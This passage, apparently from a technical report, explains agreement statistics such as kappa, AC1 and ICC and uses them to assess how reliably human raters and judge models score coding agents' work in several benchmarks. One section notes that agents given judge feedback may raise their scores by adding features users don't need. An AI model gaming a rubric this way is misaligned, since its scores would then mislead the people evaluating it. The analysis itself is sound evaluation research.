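In both tables, the raters agree exactly on 88% of artifacts, and the 12 disagreements in each table are between neighbouring scores. In the lopsided table, each rater gives 94 twos and six ones. The expected agreement is 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887, slightly more than the raters achieved, so κ = (0.88 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887) = −0.06. In the balanced table, each rater gives 32 zeros, 36 ones and 32 twos. The expected agreement is 0.32² + 0.36² + 0.32² = 0.334, so κ = 0.82.

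Lopsided tables are common in practice. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated summaries of legal reasoning. On one quality, they gave the same score 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11.

If one rater gives every artifact the same score, kappa is exactly 0 unless the other rater also gives every artifact that score. In that case, the formula divides zero by zero and kappa is undefined, although some studies report it as 0. One rater's constant scores produced a kappa of 0 for some of the labels in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms reported on social media. The two human annotators in Trace2Eval also had a kappa of 0.000 on readability.

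### Weighted kappa

Ordinary kappa treats a 0 against a 2 as no worse than a 1 against a 2. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with its size:

**weighted κ = 1 − (average observed penalty ÷ average expected penalty)**

Weighted kappa assigns a penalty of 0 to a match and 1 to a one-level difference. A two-level difference has a penalty of 2 with linear weights or 4 with quadratic weights. In the balanced table, the average observed penalty is 0.12 with either set of weights. The expected penalty is 0.87 with linear weights, which gives a kappa of 0.86, and 1.28 with quadratic weights, which gives 0.91. In the lopsided table, both versions stay at −0.06 because the raters use only two neighbouring scores.

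*How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) scores AI models for satellite and map data. Its raters often disagreed about how easy a model was to obtain and run, but always between the same two neighbouring scores. Quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.91, higher than ordinary kappa. A study using a three-level scale should state which weights it used, since quadratic weights make disagreements between neighbouring scores look small.

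Shi and colleagues report an overall "weighted κ" that averages the ordinary kappas for their eleven dimensions, weighted by each dimension's importance. Unlike the standard statistic of that name, it gives no credit for near misses.

### Several raters and missing scores

Fleiss' kappa extends chance-corrected agreement to three or more raters. For each artifact, it calculates the share of rater pairs that agree. If three raters give scores of 2, 2 and 1, one of the three pairs agrees, so the artifact's agreement is 1/3. Fleiss' kappa calculates the agreement expected by chance from all raters' pooled score frequencies, whereas Cohen's kappa keeps each rater's frequencies separate. With two raters, the two statistics differ only if the raters' score frequencies differ.

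Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

**α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)**

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with missing scores, so it is convenient when three people share the scoring and only two of them score each artifact. The evaluator chooses how much each size of disagreement counts. Menzner and Leidner (2026) explain in *Multi-Label Agreement* that alpha also includes a small correction for sample size. When there are many scores and both statistics treat disagreements the same way, alpha is almost identical to Fleiss' kappa.

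### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) treats the scores as numbers and estimates how much of their variance comes from differences between the artifacts, as opposed to differences between the raters. It therefore assumes that the step from 0 to 1 is as large as the step from 1 to 2. There are several versions. Li and colleagues use one that measures absolute agreement and treats the raters as a sample from a larger group. For a single rater, the formula is:

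**ICC = (A − E) ÷ [A + (k − 1) × E + (k ÷ n) × (R − E)]**

Here n is the number of artifacts and k is the number of raters. A, R and E are mean squares, which measure variation. A measures how much the artifacts' average scores differ, R measures how much the raters' average scores differ, and E measures the variation that remains after accounting for both.

An ordinary correlation misses a consistent difference in strictness. Suppose rater A gives half the artifacts a 1 and half a 2, and rater B always scores one level lower. The correlation between their scores is 1 even though they never give the same score, while the ICC is 0.34.

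In both the lopsided and the balanced table, the raters have the same average score as each other, so R is 0. E is 0.061 in both, because each table has 12 disagreements of one level. Only A differs. It is 0.053 in the lopsided table and 1.23 in the balanced one, so the ICC is −0.06 in the first and 0.91 in the second.

The table below compares the measures, including Gwet's AC1, which uses a different chance baseline from kappa's.

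| Measure | Question | Lopsided | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | How often do the raters give the same score? | 88% | 88% |
| Within-one agreement | How often do they avoid a 0 against a 2? | 100% | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa | Do two raters agree more than their own score frequencies would produce? | −0.06 | 0.82 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | The same, if large disagreements count more? | −0.06 | 0.91 |
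| Fleiss' kappa | Do two or more raters agree more than their pooled frequencies would produce? | −0.06 | 0.82 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared differences | Is disagreement smaller than if the scores were shuffled among the artifacts? | −0.06 | 0.91 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Do raters agree more than they would by guessing on some of the artifacts? | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| ICC, single rater | How much of the variance comes from the artifacts? | −0.06 | 0.91 |

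### Poor raters or a uniform sample?

Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most cases, if most cases fall in one category. Many statisticians call this the kappa paradox and consider it a flaw in the statistic. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends AC1 or a similar measure whenever one of two outcomes makes up more than 60% of the cases. Capable agents could easily score a 2 that often on many dimensions of a software rubric.

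AC1, developed by the statistician Kilem Gwet, has the same form as kappa but assumes that raters guess on only some of the artifacts. It estimates how many from the score frequencies, on the reasoning that evenly spread scores may be a sign of guessing. For three levels, the expected agreement is:

**(1 − sum of squared pooled frequencies) ÷ 2**

In the lopsided table this is only 0.056, so AC1 is 0.87, higher than in the balanced table. AC1 therefore stays close to exact agreement when one score dominates.

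Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that AC1 can be high even when the raters' scores are unrelated. In their example, two raters each answer yes in 90% of cases and agree in 80%. That is the lowest agreement possible at those frequencies, because the raters never say no to the same case. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76.

The lopsided table is a similar case. Each rater gives six 1s, so they can disagree on at most 12 artifacts, and they disagree on all 12. If each rater had assigned the same number of each score at random, they would agree on an expected 88.7% of the artifacts, for an AC1 of 0.88. The observed AC1 of 0.87 is therefore no evidence that either rater can recognise a 1.

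A kappa of −0.06 doesn't prove that the raters are poor. The leftover variation, E, is the same in both tables, so these raters may be as accurate as those in the balanced table but have had too few flawed artifacts for their accuracy to be visible in kappa. Suppose the sample contains six flawed artifacts, and each rater independently notices each of them half the time. About one time in six, the two raters would have no flawed artifact in common.

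When nearly all the scores are 2s, there is plenty of evidence that the raters use the 2 equally often, but almost no evidence of whether they can tell a 1 from a 2. This may not matter if an evaluator only wants a rough average for work that is nearly all good. But if the scores are meant to find flawed artifacts, the raters have not yet shown that they can do this. They need to score a more varied sample, because a different statistic cannot make up for the missing evidence.

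Having a second group score the same sample can also help show whether a low ICC comes from the sample being too uniform. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, 12 people and six language models, which are now old, scored 25 news summaries on a 0-to-5 scale. The ICC for the group's average score was 0.93 for the people and 0.57 for the models. The summaries varied enough for people to tell them apart consistently, so a uniform sample cannot fully explain the models' low ICC.

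The choice of statistic also affects how a result is labelled. Researchers often describe a kappa of 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial" and anything higher as "almost perfect", labels that Landis and Koch proposed for kappa. *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits* compared two raters with a senior colleague. Their kappas were 0.63 and 0.71, while AC1 for the same decisions was 0.89 and 0.93, which moved both from "substantial" to "almost perfect". Vach and Gerke argue against applying these labels to AC1.

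Some studies do not report kappa. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits it because its validation sets were deliberately uneven, and reports exact agreement, AC1 and PABAK instead. PABAK is a version of kappa that fixes chance agreement at 50% for yes/no verdicts. With three levels, the equivalent is one third, which gives 0.82 for both the lopsided and the balanced table. Fixing the chance level only rescales exact agreement, so it adds no information about the raters.

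Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main statistic in advance, so that nobody picks the most flattering one afterwards. They also recommend reporting the observed agreement, how often each label occurs, and the result under at least one other baseline. Weighted kappa is a sensible main statistic for a 0-to-2 rubric. Researchers can report AC1 alongside it, but should not replace it with AC1.

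### One score, one total, one agent

All these figures describe single scores, but most readers of a benchmark care about totals and averages, which can be more reliable or less.

A total score across several dimensions is more reliable than its parts if the qualities tend to occur together and the raters' errors do not. Suppose five equally weighted dimensions each have a reliability of 0.40, meaning that 40% of the variance in scores reflects real differences in quality. If the qualities correlate at 0.5 and the errors are independent, the reliability of the total is 0.67, because errors on different dimensions partly cancel. If the errors also correlate at 0.5, perhaps because a rater who likes one feature scores everything else generously, the reliability stays at 0.40.

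An agent's average over many tasks is usually much steadier than its score on a single artifact. If rating errors have a standard deviation of 15 points per artifact and are independent, their effect on an average over 129 tasks has a standard deviation of 15 ÷ √129 = 1.3 points. Whether that is good enough depends on how close the agents are. If their true averages have a standard deviation of 4 points, the reliability of the averages is 0.90, but if it is 1 point, the reliability falls to 0.36. The choice of tasks and the agent's own luck add further uncertainty. Averaging also doesn't reduce errors that recur across tasks, such as a judge model's bias towards one agent's style.

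### Adding more raters

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliable the average of k raters will be from the reliability r of one:

**reliability of the average = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]**

If one rater has a reliability of 0.40, three raters together have a reliability of 3 × 0.40 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.40) = 0.67. Reaching 0.80 would take six raters.

The formula can also convert a group's figure into one for a single rater, so that groups of different sizes can be compared. For the news summaries, 0.93 for 12 people corresponds to about 0.53 for one person, and 0.57 for six models corresponds to about 0.18 for one model.

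The prediction assumes that the raters are equally reliable and that their errors are independent. The errors of three runs of one judge model are not independent. If the model misreads an anchor or tends to overlook a certain kind of bug, it will probably do so in every run.

Suppose 40% of the variance in a judge model's scores reflects quality, 30% comes from errors that the model repeats, and 30% changes randomly from run to run. Averaging three runs cuts the random part to a third but leaves the repeated errors unchanged, so the share that reflects quality rises from 40% to 50%. More runs can't raise that share above 57%, whereas averaging three independent raters would raise it to 67%.

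In this case, the scores from any two runs would correlate at 0.70, because the runs repeat the same errors as well as the same correct judgements. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives 0.88 for three runs. This is a fair estimate of how closely another three runs of the same model would match these three, but it is far too high for how well the scores reflect quality.

Shi and colleagues measure consistency as the share of their three runs that give the most common grade, so grades of 2, 2 and 1 have a consistency of 0.67. This figure also needs a baseline, since three grades picked uniformly at random would have an average consistency of 0.63.

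Using different models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation φ of 0.39, and the number of independent votes they were worth is:

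**effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × φ] = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2**

All nine models were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. The models are old now, and the task was not software. Kohli did not test repeated runs of one model, but these would probably share at least as many errors as models from different companies do.

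### What a study should report

The most useful thing to publish is the full table of scores for each dimension, which has nine numbers, with one rater's 0s, 1s and 2s in the rows and the other's in the columns. Readers can use it to calculate any of the two-rater statistics and to see whether the disagreements lie between 0 and 1 or between 1 and 2. They can also see whether one rater is more generous, which Shi and colleagues report as signed bias, the average of the judge model's score minus the reference score.

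*Measuring agreement among several raters* recommends also calculating a separate kappa for each level, which shows which scores raters disagree on. In the balanced table, kappa for whether an artifact deserves a given score is 0.86 for 0 and 2 but 0.74 for 1, because every disagreement involves a 1.

Each dimension needs its own table, because combined figures can hide weak agreement on individual dimensions. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the models' average score had an ICC of 0.94 on the 0-to-5 scale across all six sets of material, but 0.57 on news summaries. Scores vary more in a combined sample than within its parts, which raises the ICC even if the raters are no more accurate.

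Every agreement figure also needs a confidence interval. For exact agreement of 88% on 100 artifacts, the 95% interval runs from about 80% to 93%. In *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa*, Gwet warns that a variance formula built into widely used software is not valid for confidence intervals around Fleiss' kappa. A common alternative is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws artifacts at random with replacement, recalculates the statistic for each of thousands of draws, and takes the middle 95% of the results. The bootstrap should draw whole artifacts rather than individual scores, because 616 scores from 56 artifacts with 11 scores each are not independent.

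For the balanced table, the interval for kappa runs from about 0.72 to 0.92. For the lopsided table, even the bootstrap fails, because the sample has no artifacts to which both raters gave a 1. Kappa therefore never rises above 0 in any resample, and the interval is far too narrow. If just three of the 88 artifacts with matching 2s had matching 1s instead, exact agreement would still be 88%, but kappa would be 0.27.

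The remedy is to include enough 0s and 1s in the sample from the start. At the lopsided frequencies, each rater would give only about three 1s in a sample of 56 artifacts. An evaluator can add attempts by weaker agents, or early versions that an agent later repaired. Some of these should be close to the boundaries between levels, because raters can easily tell a blank page from a finished application. Since a more varied sample raises kappa, the study should also report agreement on a random sample of the work that the benchmark scores.

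## How well do human raters and judge models agree in practice?

Published agreement figures for rubric scores range from chance level to nearly perfect. The low figures come from Trace2Eval, in which Shi and colleagues scored coding agents' work from 0 to 2. Their judge model agreed with people only slightly more than chance would predict, and their two human annotators agreed with each other only modestly. Three other studies of agents report much higher agreement, but they scored different things in different ways.

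### Trace2Eval's 56 artifacts

Two annotators and the judge model each scored the same 56 artifacts on all eleven dimensions, which gives 616 pairs of scores for any two raters. The judge model's score is the rounded average of three runs. A third annotator provided the reference scores. The table gives the ordinary kappa for each dimension, and the last row weights the dimensions by their importance in the rubric.

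| Dimension | Two people | People and reference | Judge and people | Judge and reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement implementation | 0.303 | 0.532 | 0.075 | 0.188 |
| Code execution | 0.622 | 0.762 | 0.283 | 0.287 |
| Data authenticity | 0.312 | 0.589 | 0.265 | 0.248 |
| Readability | 0.000 | 0.148 | −0.028 | −0.057 |
| Robustness | 0.074 | 0.452 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Use of time and memory | 0.407 | 0.631 | −0.008 | −0.020 |
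| Repair cost | 0.160 | 0.425 | 0.064 | 0.013 |
| Architecture and technical choice | 0.317 | 0.397 | 0.306 | 0.387 |
| Interface and interaction | 0.527 | 0.732 | 0.130 | 0.138 |
| Information presentation | 0.366 | 0.578 | 0.288 | 0.324 |
| Feature richness | 0.289 | 0.123 | 0.113 | 0.135 |
| **Weighted mean** | **0.341** | **0.542** | **0.144** | **0.173** |

The two human raters agreed most on execution, followed by the interface. Their kappa averaged 0.46 on the four dimensions that require a running program and 0.22 on the seven that require only the source code.

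Readability is at the other extreme, but its kappa of 0.000 is weak evidence about the annotators' skill, because the sample probably had too few exceptions to the usual score to show whether anyone recognises unreadable code. The judge model's readability scores had the same average as the reference scores and never differed from them by two levels. Those facts and the judge model's kappa of −0.057 are exactly what would result if the judge model and the reference each gave the less common score to three of the 56 artifacts, but not to the same three. They would then agree on 50 artifacts, or 89%.

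On robustness, the judge model probably gave all 56 artifacts a 1, although at least ten of them had a reference score of 2. Its kappa was exactly zero against both the reference and the human raters, which suggests that it gave every artifact the same score. That score can't have been 2, because the judge model averaged 0.18 below the reference. A constant 0 would require 46 of the 56 reference scores to be 0, which is hard to believe.

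In the benchmark itself, every agent averages between 81% and 98% of the maximum for robustness, so the judge model must have given many 2s. The benchmark's artifacts may have been better than those in the calibration study, or the study may have used a different judge model. Either way, the study's results are a poor guide to how accurate the benchmark's robustness scores are.

With only 56 artifacts, a kappa near 0.3 could easily be off by 0.2 in either direction, so the order of neighbouring dimensions in the table means little. The difference between execution and readability is much larger than 0.2, though some of it may be because few artifacts had unreadable code.

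### Does the judge model match people?

Shi and colleagues conclude that the judge model agrees with the reference about as well as people do on several dimensions and can partly replace human scoring. They base this on the agreement on whether work is usable and the results on selected dimensions.

The judge model agreed with the reference on whether a score should be 0 in 93.0% of cases, almost the same as the human annotators' 92.9%. But this measure treats a 1 and a 2 as the same score and does not correct for chance. If 7% of the reference scores were 0, a judge model that never gave a 0 would also reach 93%. The distinction between 1 and 2 matters in the benchmark because first attempts averaged 77% to 92% of the maximum, so differences among agents must come largely from how often they earn a 2 instead of a 1.

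The judge model's scores were within one level of the reference 97.5% of the time, compared with 95.2% for the human annotators. The published percentages imply that the judge model was two levels away 17 times in 616, while each annotator was two levels away about 36 times on average. This doesn't necessarily show better judgment, because a score of 1 is always within one level of the reference on a 0-to-2 scale, and the judge model seems to have given only 1s on robustness.

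Nearly half of the annotators' two-level differences were on feature richness, one of the dimensions on which the judge model appears to do better than people. The model's kappa with the reference was 0.135, compared with 0.123 for the annotators. The annotators scored 0.70 below the reference on average and agreed with each other (0.289) more than with the adjudicator, who apparently understood "feature richness" differently from both of them. The model's slightly higher kappa is therefore due more to this difference in interpretation than to the model's accuracy.

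The results on architecture support the claim better. The judge model matched the reference about as well as the annotators did (0.387 against 0.397), and it agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other (0.306 against 0.317). Its agreement was also fairly close to the human level on data authenticity and information presentation. These three dimensions make up 20% of the total weight.

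The adjudicator had seen the annotators' scores and may have leaned towards them, which would inflate the kappa of 0.542 between the annotators and the reference. But some rise above the kappa of 0.341 between annotators would be normal even with an independent adjudicator, because an accurate reference agrees with each imperfect rater better than two imperfect raters agree with each other. The published results can't show how much of the rise came from each cause.

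The two people and the judge model scored the same artifacts, so an unusual sample can't explain the differences in their agreement. The weighted mean kappa was 0.341 between the two people and 0.144 between the judge model and a person. The judge model did worse even though its scores were averaged over three runs and the researchers had tuned its instructions to match reference scores, apparently on these same artifacts. On execution, the judge model's kappa with people was less than half the kappa between the two people.

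The judge model's average bias was close to zero (+0.02), but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled. It scored execution and data authenticity each 0.16 higher than the reference, but robustness 0.18 lower and feature richness 0.23 lower. These biases would raise the scores of an agent whose programs often fail to run and lower the scores of one that writes robust code.

### Did the benchmark measure eleven separate dimensions?

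The benchmark's results on each dimension raise a different doubt, because the gaps between some dimensions barely vary. Shi and colleagues tested 19 combinations of a model and a harness, before and after a revision, and published the average score on every dimension for all 38 sets of artifacts. In all 38, execution is exactly 2.0 points below requirement implementation, and information presentation is 1.6 points above interface and interaction. Robustness is 2.2 points below readability in all but the two sets where readability had reached 100.

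Separate grading could hardly produce such constant gaps. Each average covers three runs on 129 tasks, so if one run gave one artifact a score one level higher, the average would move by:

**100 × (1 ÷ 3) ÷ 2 ÷ 129 = 0.13 points**

Changing a few grades would therefore be enough to change a gap visibly, and each average contains hundreds of grades. Individual artifacts don't follow the pattern either. For example, the login service that failed to compile scored 1 for requirements and 0 for execution.

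The simplest explanation is that someone calculated the dimension scores by adding fixed amounts to the three group scores or subtracting fixed amounts from them. Whatever the cause, these tables are weak evidence that the judge model measured eleven things separately, and they can't show that an agent is unusually good or bad at execution, for example.

The three group scores vary independently. With the Claude Code harness, LongCat-2.0 and GLM-5.3 scored almost the same on code quality (90.9 and 90.7), but GLM-5.3 scored nearly six points higher on user experience.

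### What happened when agents received the scores as feedback

If a rubric identifies real defects, agents should be able to use its results to improve their work. To test this, Shi and colleagues had one agent list the weaknesses that the judge model had found in each first attempt. A second agent turned the list into repair instructions, and a third checked that the instructions were feasible and faithful to the user's request. The original model then revised its artifact, and the judge model scored the revision.

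Because a second attempt might raise scores even without feedback, each model also revised the same first attempt using only the original request. Scores rose by an average of 4.3 points without feedback and 10.05 points with it. All 19 combinations gained more with feedback, by 3.0 to 13.5 points. The largest total gain was 19.3 points, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code. Claude Fable 5, which had the best first attempts in the same harness, gained 5.0 points.

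The averages don't show how often feedback failed to raise the score. In the 18 combinations for which the paper reports results by task, the score rose on 68% of tasks after feedback, stayed the same on 12% and fell on 20%. Some of the drops may be scoring noise, but agents can also break working parts of a program while fixing others.

The experiment shows that agents can act on the feedback. It is weaker evidence that users would prefer the results, because the feedback and the final scores came from the same rubric. If the judge model tends to give higher scores for something users don't need, the feedback will lead agents to add it, and their scores will rise.

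The login service shows both possibilities. After feedback, the agent installed the missing tools, repaired the code and sent the running service a login request, which returned the correct user's details. This was a real improvement, whatever the rubric's flaws. The agent also added a login form, which raised two scores from 0 to 2 but may have been of no use to the user. To find out how much of the average gain was useful, people would have to compare the versions revised with and without feedback, not knowing which was which.

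### 0-to-2 scores for agents' values

Agreement was much higher in another study that used 0-to-2 items, although it concerned agents' values and not the quality of their code. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has 4,335 tasks in which two values conflict. For example, an agent might have to choose between following an official procedure and protecting someone the procedure would harm. The agent's actions in each task show which value it puts first.

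Each task has one set of items for each value. Each item covers a particular point in the agent's work and describes the behaviour that earns a 0, a 1 or a 2. The judge model must give most weight to what the agent changed and what its tools returned, less to which tools it called, and least to its written reasoning. The score for each value is a weighted sum of its item scores.

To check the judge model, psychologists scored 100 trajectories with the same items, without knowing which model had produced them or how the judge had scored them. The rank correlation between the human and judge scores for each value was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 0.94), where 1 means that both sets of scores give the same order. The psychologists and the judge model also agreed 92% of the time on whether the agent leaned towards the first value, the second or neither.

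These figures are not comparable with Trace2Eval's kappas, because a rank correlation ignores consistent differences in strictness. The correlation here is also between sums of several items, in which errors partly cancel. Each value has between five and six checkpoints per task on average. If each checkpoint yields one item, all the items measure the same tendency and their errors are independent, a correlation of only 0.64 on single items would produce 0.91 for the sum, according to the Spearman–Brown formula.

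Dong and colleagues had psychologists review 5,120 candidate tasks. The psychologists removed 785 and repaired or rewrote another 693. Among other requirements, the two values in a task had to lead to visibly different behaviour. They also checked every rubric and changed 373. The agreement study therefore used only tasks that experts had already found possible to score. This filtering is sensible for a benchmark, but agreement would probably be lower on unfiltered tasks.

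### Yes/no criteria for coding tasks

The highest agreement on coding work comes from narrow yes/no criteria. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 284 tasks of three kinds: answering questions about a large program, writing tests, and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Experts wrote an average of 10 to 17 criteria per task, depending on the kind. One refactoring criterion is that the agent moved a certain piece of code from one file into a package that other parts of the program can use.

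People and three judge models graded the same 200 criteria on answers written by Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

| Judge model | Kappa with people | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.78 | 0.89 |

Raghavendra and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 as the benchmark's judge, though its lead over GPT-5 is small. If half of the correct verdicts were yes, Opus 4.5's kappa of 0.88 would mean agreement on 188 of the 200 criteria, and GPT-5's kappa of 0.84 would mean agreement on 184. Using the same sample to pick the best of three judge models and to measure their accuracy also makes the winner look slightly better than it is. But even the weakest of the three agreed with people far more than Trace2Eval's judge model did.

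Opus 4.5 was also consistent across runs. It graded 30 answers five times and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of the 510 criteria. The average kappa between pairs of runs was 0.98, compared with 0.88 between Opus 4.5 and human raters, so repeating the grading would remove hardly any of its disagreement with them.

Three newer judge models agreed with one another less than Opus 4.5 agreed with itself. Their pairwise kappas ranged from 0.74 to 0.84 on 1,306 verdicts. Changing the judge model may therefore change the results, even if each model gives very consistent verdicts when repeated. Raghavendra and colleagues advise comparing agents only when the same version of the same judge has scored them.

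Two features of the method probably raised agreement. Three experts reviewed every task, and the researchers deleted any criterion that at least two of them considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. The researchers also instructed the judge model to decide only whether the described behaviour is present, not to form its own opinion of the code, so the experts who wrote the criteria determine what counts as good code. Kappa measures only how consistently the judge model and people applied those criteria, so a high value doesn't show that the criteria were right.

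### Scoring an agent one step at a time

*ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scored every step of an agent's trajectory on four broad dimensions: whether the step served the goal, how efficient it was, how well it used the available information, and whether the agent checked its results. The 320 tasks come from eight fields, including finance, law and travel, so most do not involve programming.

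Three experts scored 50 steps, which gave 200 scores to compare with the judge model's. The kappa between the judge model and the average expert score was 0.851, and the kappa among the experts was 0.874. Agreement was highest on whether a step served the goal (0.872) and lowest on whether the agent checked its results (0.829). When the judge model and the experts disagreed, they differed by no more than one level in 87% of cases.

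The scale ran from 0 to 1, not 0 to 2. Wu and colleagues call it a five-level scale but list six values, in steps of 0.2. In a trajectory they reproduce, the judge model also gave unlisted scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and an average of three human scores will often fall between the listed values too. Someone must have rounded or grouped the scores before calculating kappa, but the paper doesn't explain how. It also doesn't say whether the kappa is weighted to count near misses as partial agreement. If it is, 0.851 is probably higher than an unweighted kappa for the same scores would be.

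The four dimensions sound as broad as Trace2Eval's, but each task has its own anchors, which makes them much more specific. In one task, the agent must compare a company's sales records with its bank payments and invoices, using three files. To get the top score for efficiency, it must read all three files in one call or combine reading them with other work. If it takes ten or more steps when three or four would be enough, its score falls in the lowest band. People can count steps and calls, so they have little room to disagree about efficiency.

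### Why do the figures differ so much?

The table shows how many things change from one study to the next.

| Study | What raters scored | Scale | Agreement between judge model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Whole artifacts on broad dimensions | 0 to 2 | Weighted mean kappa 0.144 |
| Dong and colleagues | Trajectories on anchored items | 0 to 2, then summed | Rank correlation 0.91 |
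| Raghavendra and colleagues | Answers and code changes on narrow criteria | Yes/no | Kappa 0.78 to 0.88 |
| Wu and colleagues | Single steps, with anchors for each task | 0 to 1 | Kappa 0.851 |

A weak judge model can't be the whole explanation, because human raters also agreed with each other less in Trace2Eval, where their kappa was 0.341, than in ClawTrack, where it was 0.874. Even if ClawTrack's kappa counts near misses as partial agreement, the gap is large. Something about the rubric, the work or the way people examined it must have made scoring harder in Trace2Eval. The judge model added to the disagreement, since it agreed with people less than they agreed with each other on every dimension.

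Specific anchors are a more likely cause of high agreement than having few levels, since ClawTrack has more levels than Trace2Eval but reports much higher agreement. SWE Atlas names the exact change to look for, ClawTrack describes what good and bad steps look like in each task, and Agent-ValueBench describes the behaviour behind every score. Trace2Eval applies the same general anchors to 129 very different tasks. In SLR-EVAL, two people using yes/no criteria reached a kappa of 0.75 on reviews of software designs, which also fits this explanation.

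The studies also differed in how much evidence raters had to find for themselves. In the other three studies, people and judge models read a fixed text, such as an answer, a code change or a log of the agent's actions. In Trace2Eval, raters had to run a program and decide which buttons to press. Two raters may apply an anchor in the same way and still disagree because only one of them found a broken page. This would help explain why the judge model did so much worse than people on execution and the interface. But people agreed best on those dimensions, so having to look for evidence doesn't always prevent agreement.

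Human raters may agree more on execution than on readability because they can observe whether a program starts, while readability depends partly on the reader. The difference could also come from how often each score was given. Broken programs get many 0s for execution, but almost all the code may have been readable enough to earn the same score, which can lower kappa. The published kappas aren't enough to tell these explanations apart without the full table of scores for each dimension.

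The studies also differ in how they sampled and selected material. Dong and colleagues chose trajectories from different ranges of the judge model's scores, in nearly the same proportions as the full benchmark, so this probably didn't inflate their result much. However, they had already removed material that experts found unclear, as had Raghavendra and colleagues. Trace2Eval kept all eleven dimensions, even those on which the annotators barely agreed.

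These studies differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most. One experiment could test two of the differences. Several people would score the same set of programs, some with Trace2Eval's general anchors and others with anchors written for each task. Half of each group would run the programs themselves, and the other half would watch the same recording of someone using them. If agreement rose mainly with the task-specific anchors, the general wording was the main problem, whereas if it rose mainly with the recording, the raters had been looking at different evidence.

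## Which errors do judge models repeat, and what reduces them?

Averaging several runs of a judge model reduces its random errors but not the ones it repeats. Many of the repeated errors push scores in one direction.

Suppose experts score 40 of 100 artifacts 1 for robustness and the other 60 a 2, and a judge model scores all 100 a 2. The model gives the same scores every time and is never more than one level from the experts, but it is wrong about all 40 artifacts with a fault. Its average is 2.0 instead of the experts' 1.6, whether it scores each artifact once or 300 times. If it instead made this mistake at random in 20% of runs, the majority score from three runs would be right about 90% of the time.

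### Leniency, strictness and the score of 1

A judge model can misplace one or both of the two cutoffs on the hidden scale described earlier. In this invented example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and experts put the cutoffs at 30 and 70, so 40% of artifacts deserve a 1.

| Judge model | Cutoffs | Share given 0 / 1 / 2 | Artifacts that deserve a 1 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
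| Same as experts | 30 and 70 | 30 / 40 / 30 | All get a 1 | 1.0 |
| Lenient | 10 and 50 | 10 / 40 / 50 | Half get a 2 | 1.4 |
| Strict | 50 and 90 | 50 / 40 / 10 | Half get a 0 | 0.6 |
| Avoids the middle | 45 and 55 | 45 / 10 / 45 | Three quarters get a 0 or a 2 | 1.0 |
| Overuses the middle | 10 and 90 | 10 / 80 / 10 | All get a 1, as do many others | 1.0 |

The lenient and strict judge models give the right number of 1s, but half of those 1s go to the wrong artifacts. The judge models that avoid or overuse the middle score have the right average, so comparing their averages with the experts' would not reveal their errors. The judge model in Trace2Eval apparently gave every artifact in the calibration study a 1 for robustness, which is an extreme case of overuse.

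Rao and Callison-Burch found that one judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, was lenient and avoided the middle of the scale. They tested it on 100 chatbot conversations that a language model had written to show different levels of quality, and compared its scores with reference scores. The judge rated four qualities, such as helpfulness, on a four-level scale. Depending on the quality, it matched the reference exactly in 38% to 58% of cases and came within one level in 85% to 93%. The table adds up the published results for all four qualities.

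| Reference level | Judged lowest | Judged second | Judged third | Judged highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest (61 cases) | 40 | 16 | 3 | 2 |
| Second (107) | 12 | 25 | 29 | 41 |
| Third (113) | 2 | 3 | 7 | 101 |
| Highest (100) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 98 |

The judge model gave the top level to nearly all the answers whose reference score was the top level, but also to 101 of the 113 whose reference score was one level lower. Within-one agreement counts all 101 errors as matches. On a 0-to-2 scale, the same leniency would hide much of the difference between capable agents, which differ mainly in how often they earn a 2 instead of a 1. The reference scores did not come from human experts, and a second round of scoring on half the conversations reproduced them imperfectly, but random errors in them would not produce such a one-sided pattern.

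Leniency can also favour some agents over others. In another of Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, two judge models applied 931 yes/no criteria to the work of three research agents. They disagreed on 600 of 2,793 verdicts, and in 452 of those Gemini 3 Flash passed the work and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed it. Gemini's scores were 15 points higher than Claude's for OpenAI's agent but only 4 points higher for Grok's. This made OpenAI's lead over Grok 15 points with Gemini as judge and 4 with Claude. No expert checked which figure was more accurate.

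### When judge models are stricter than experts

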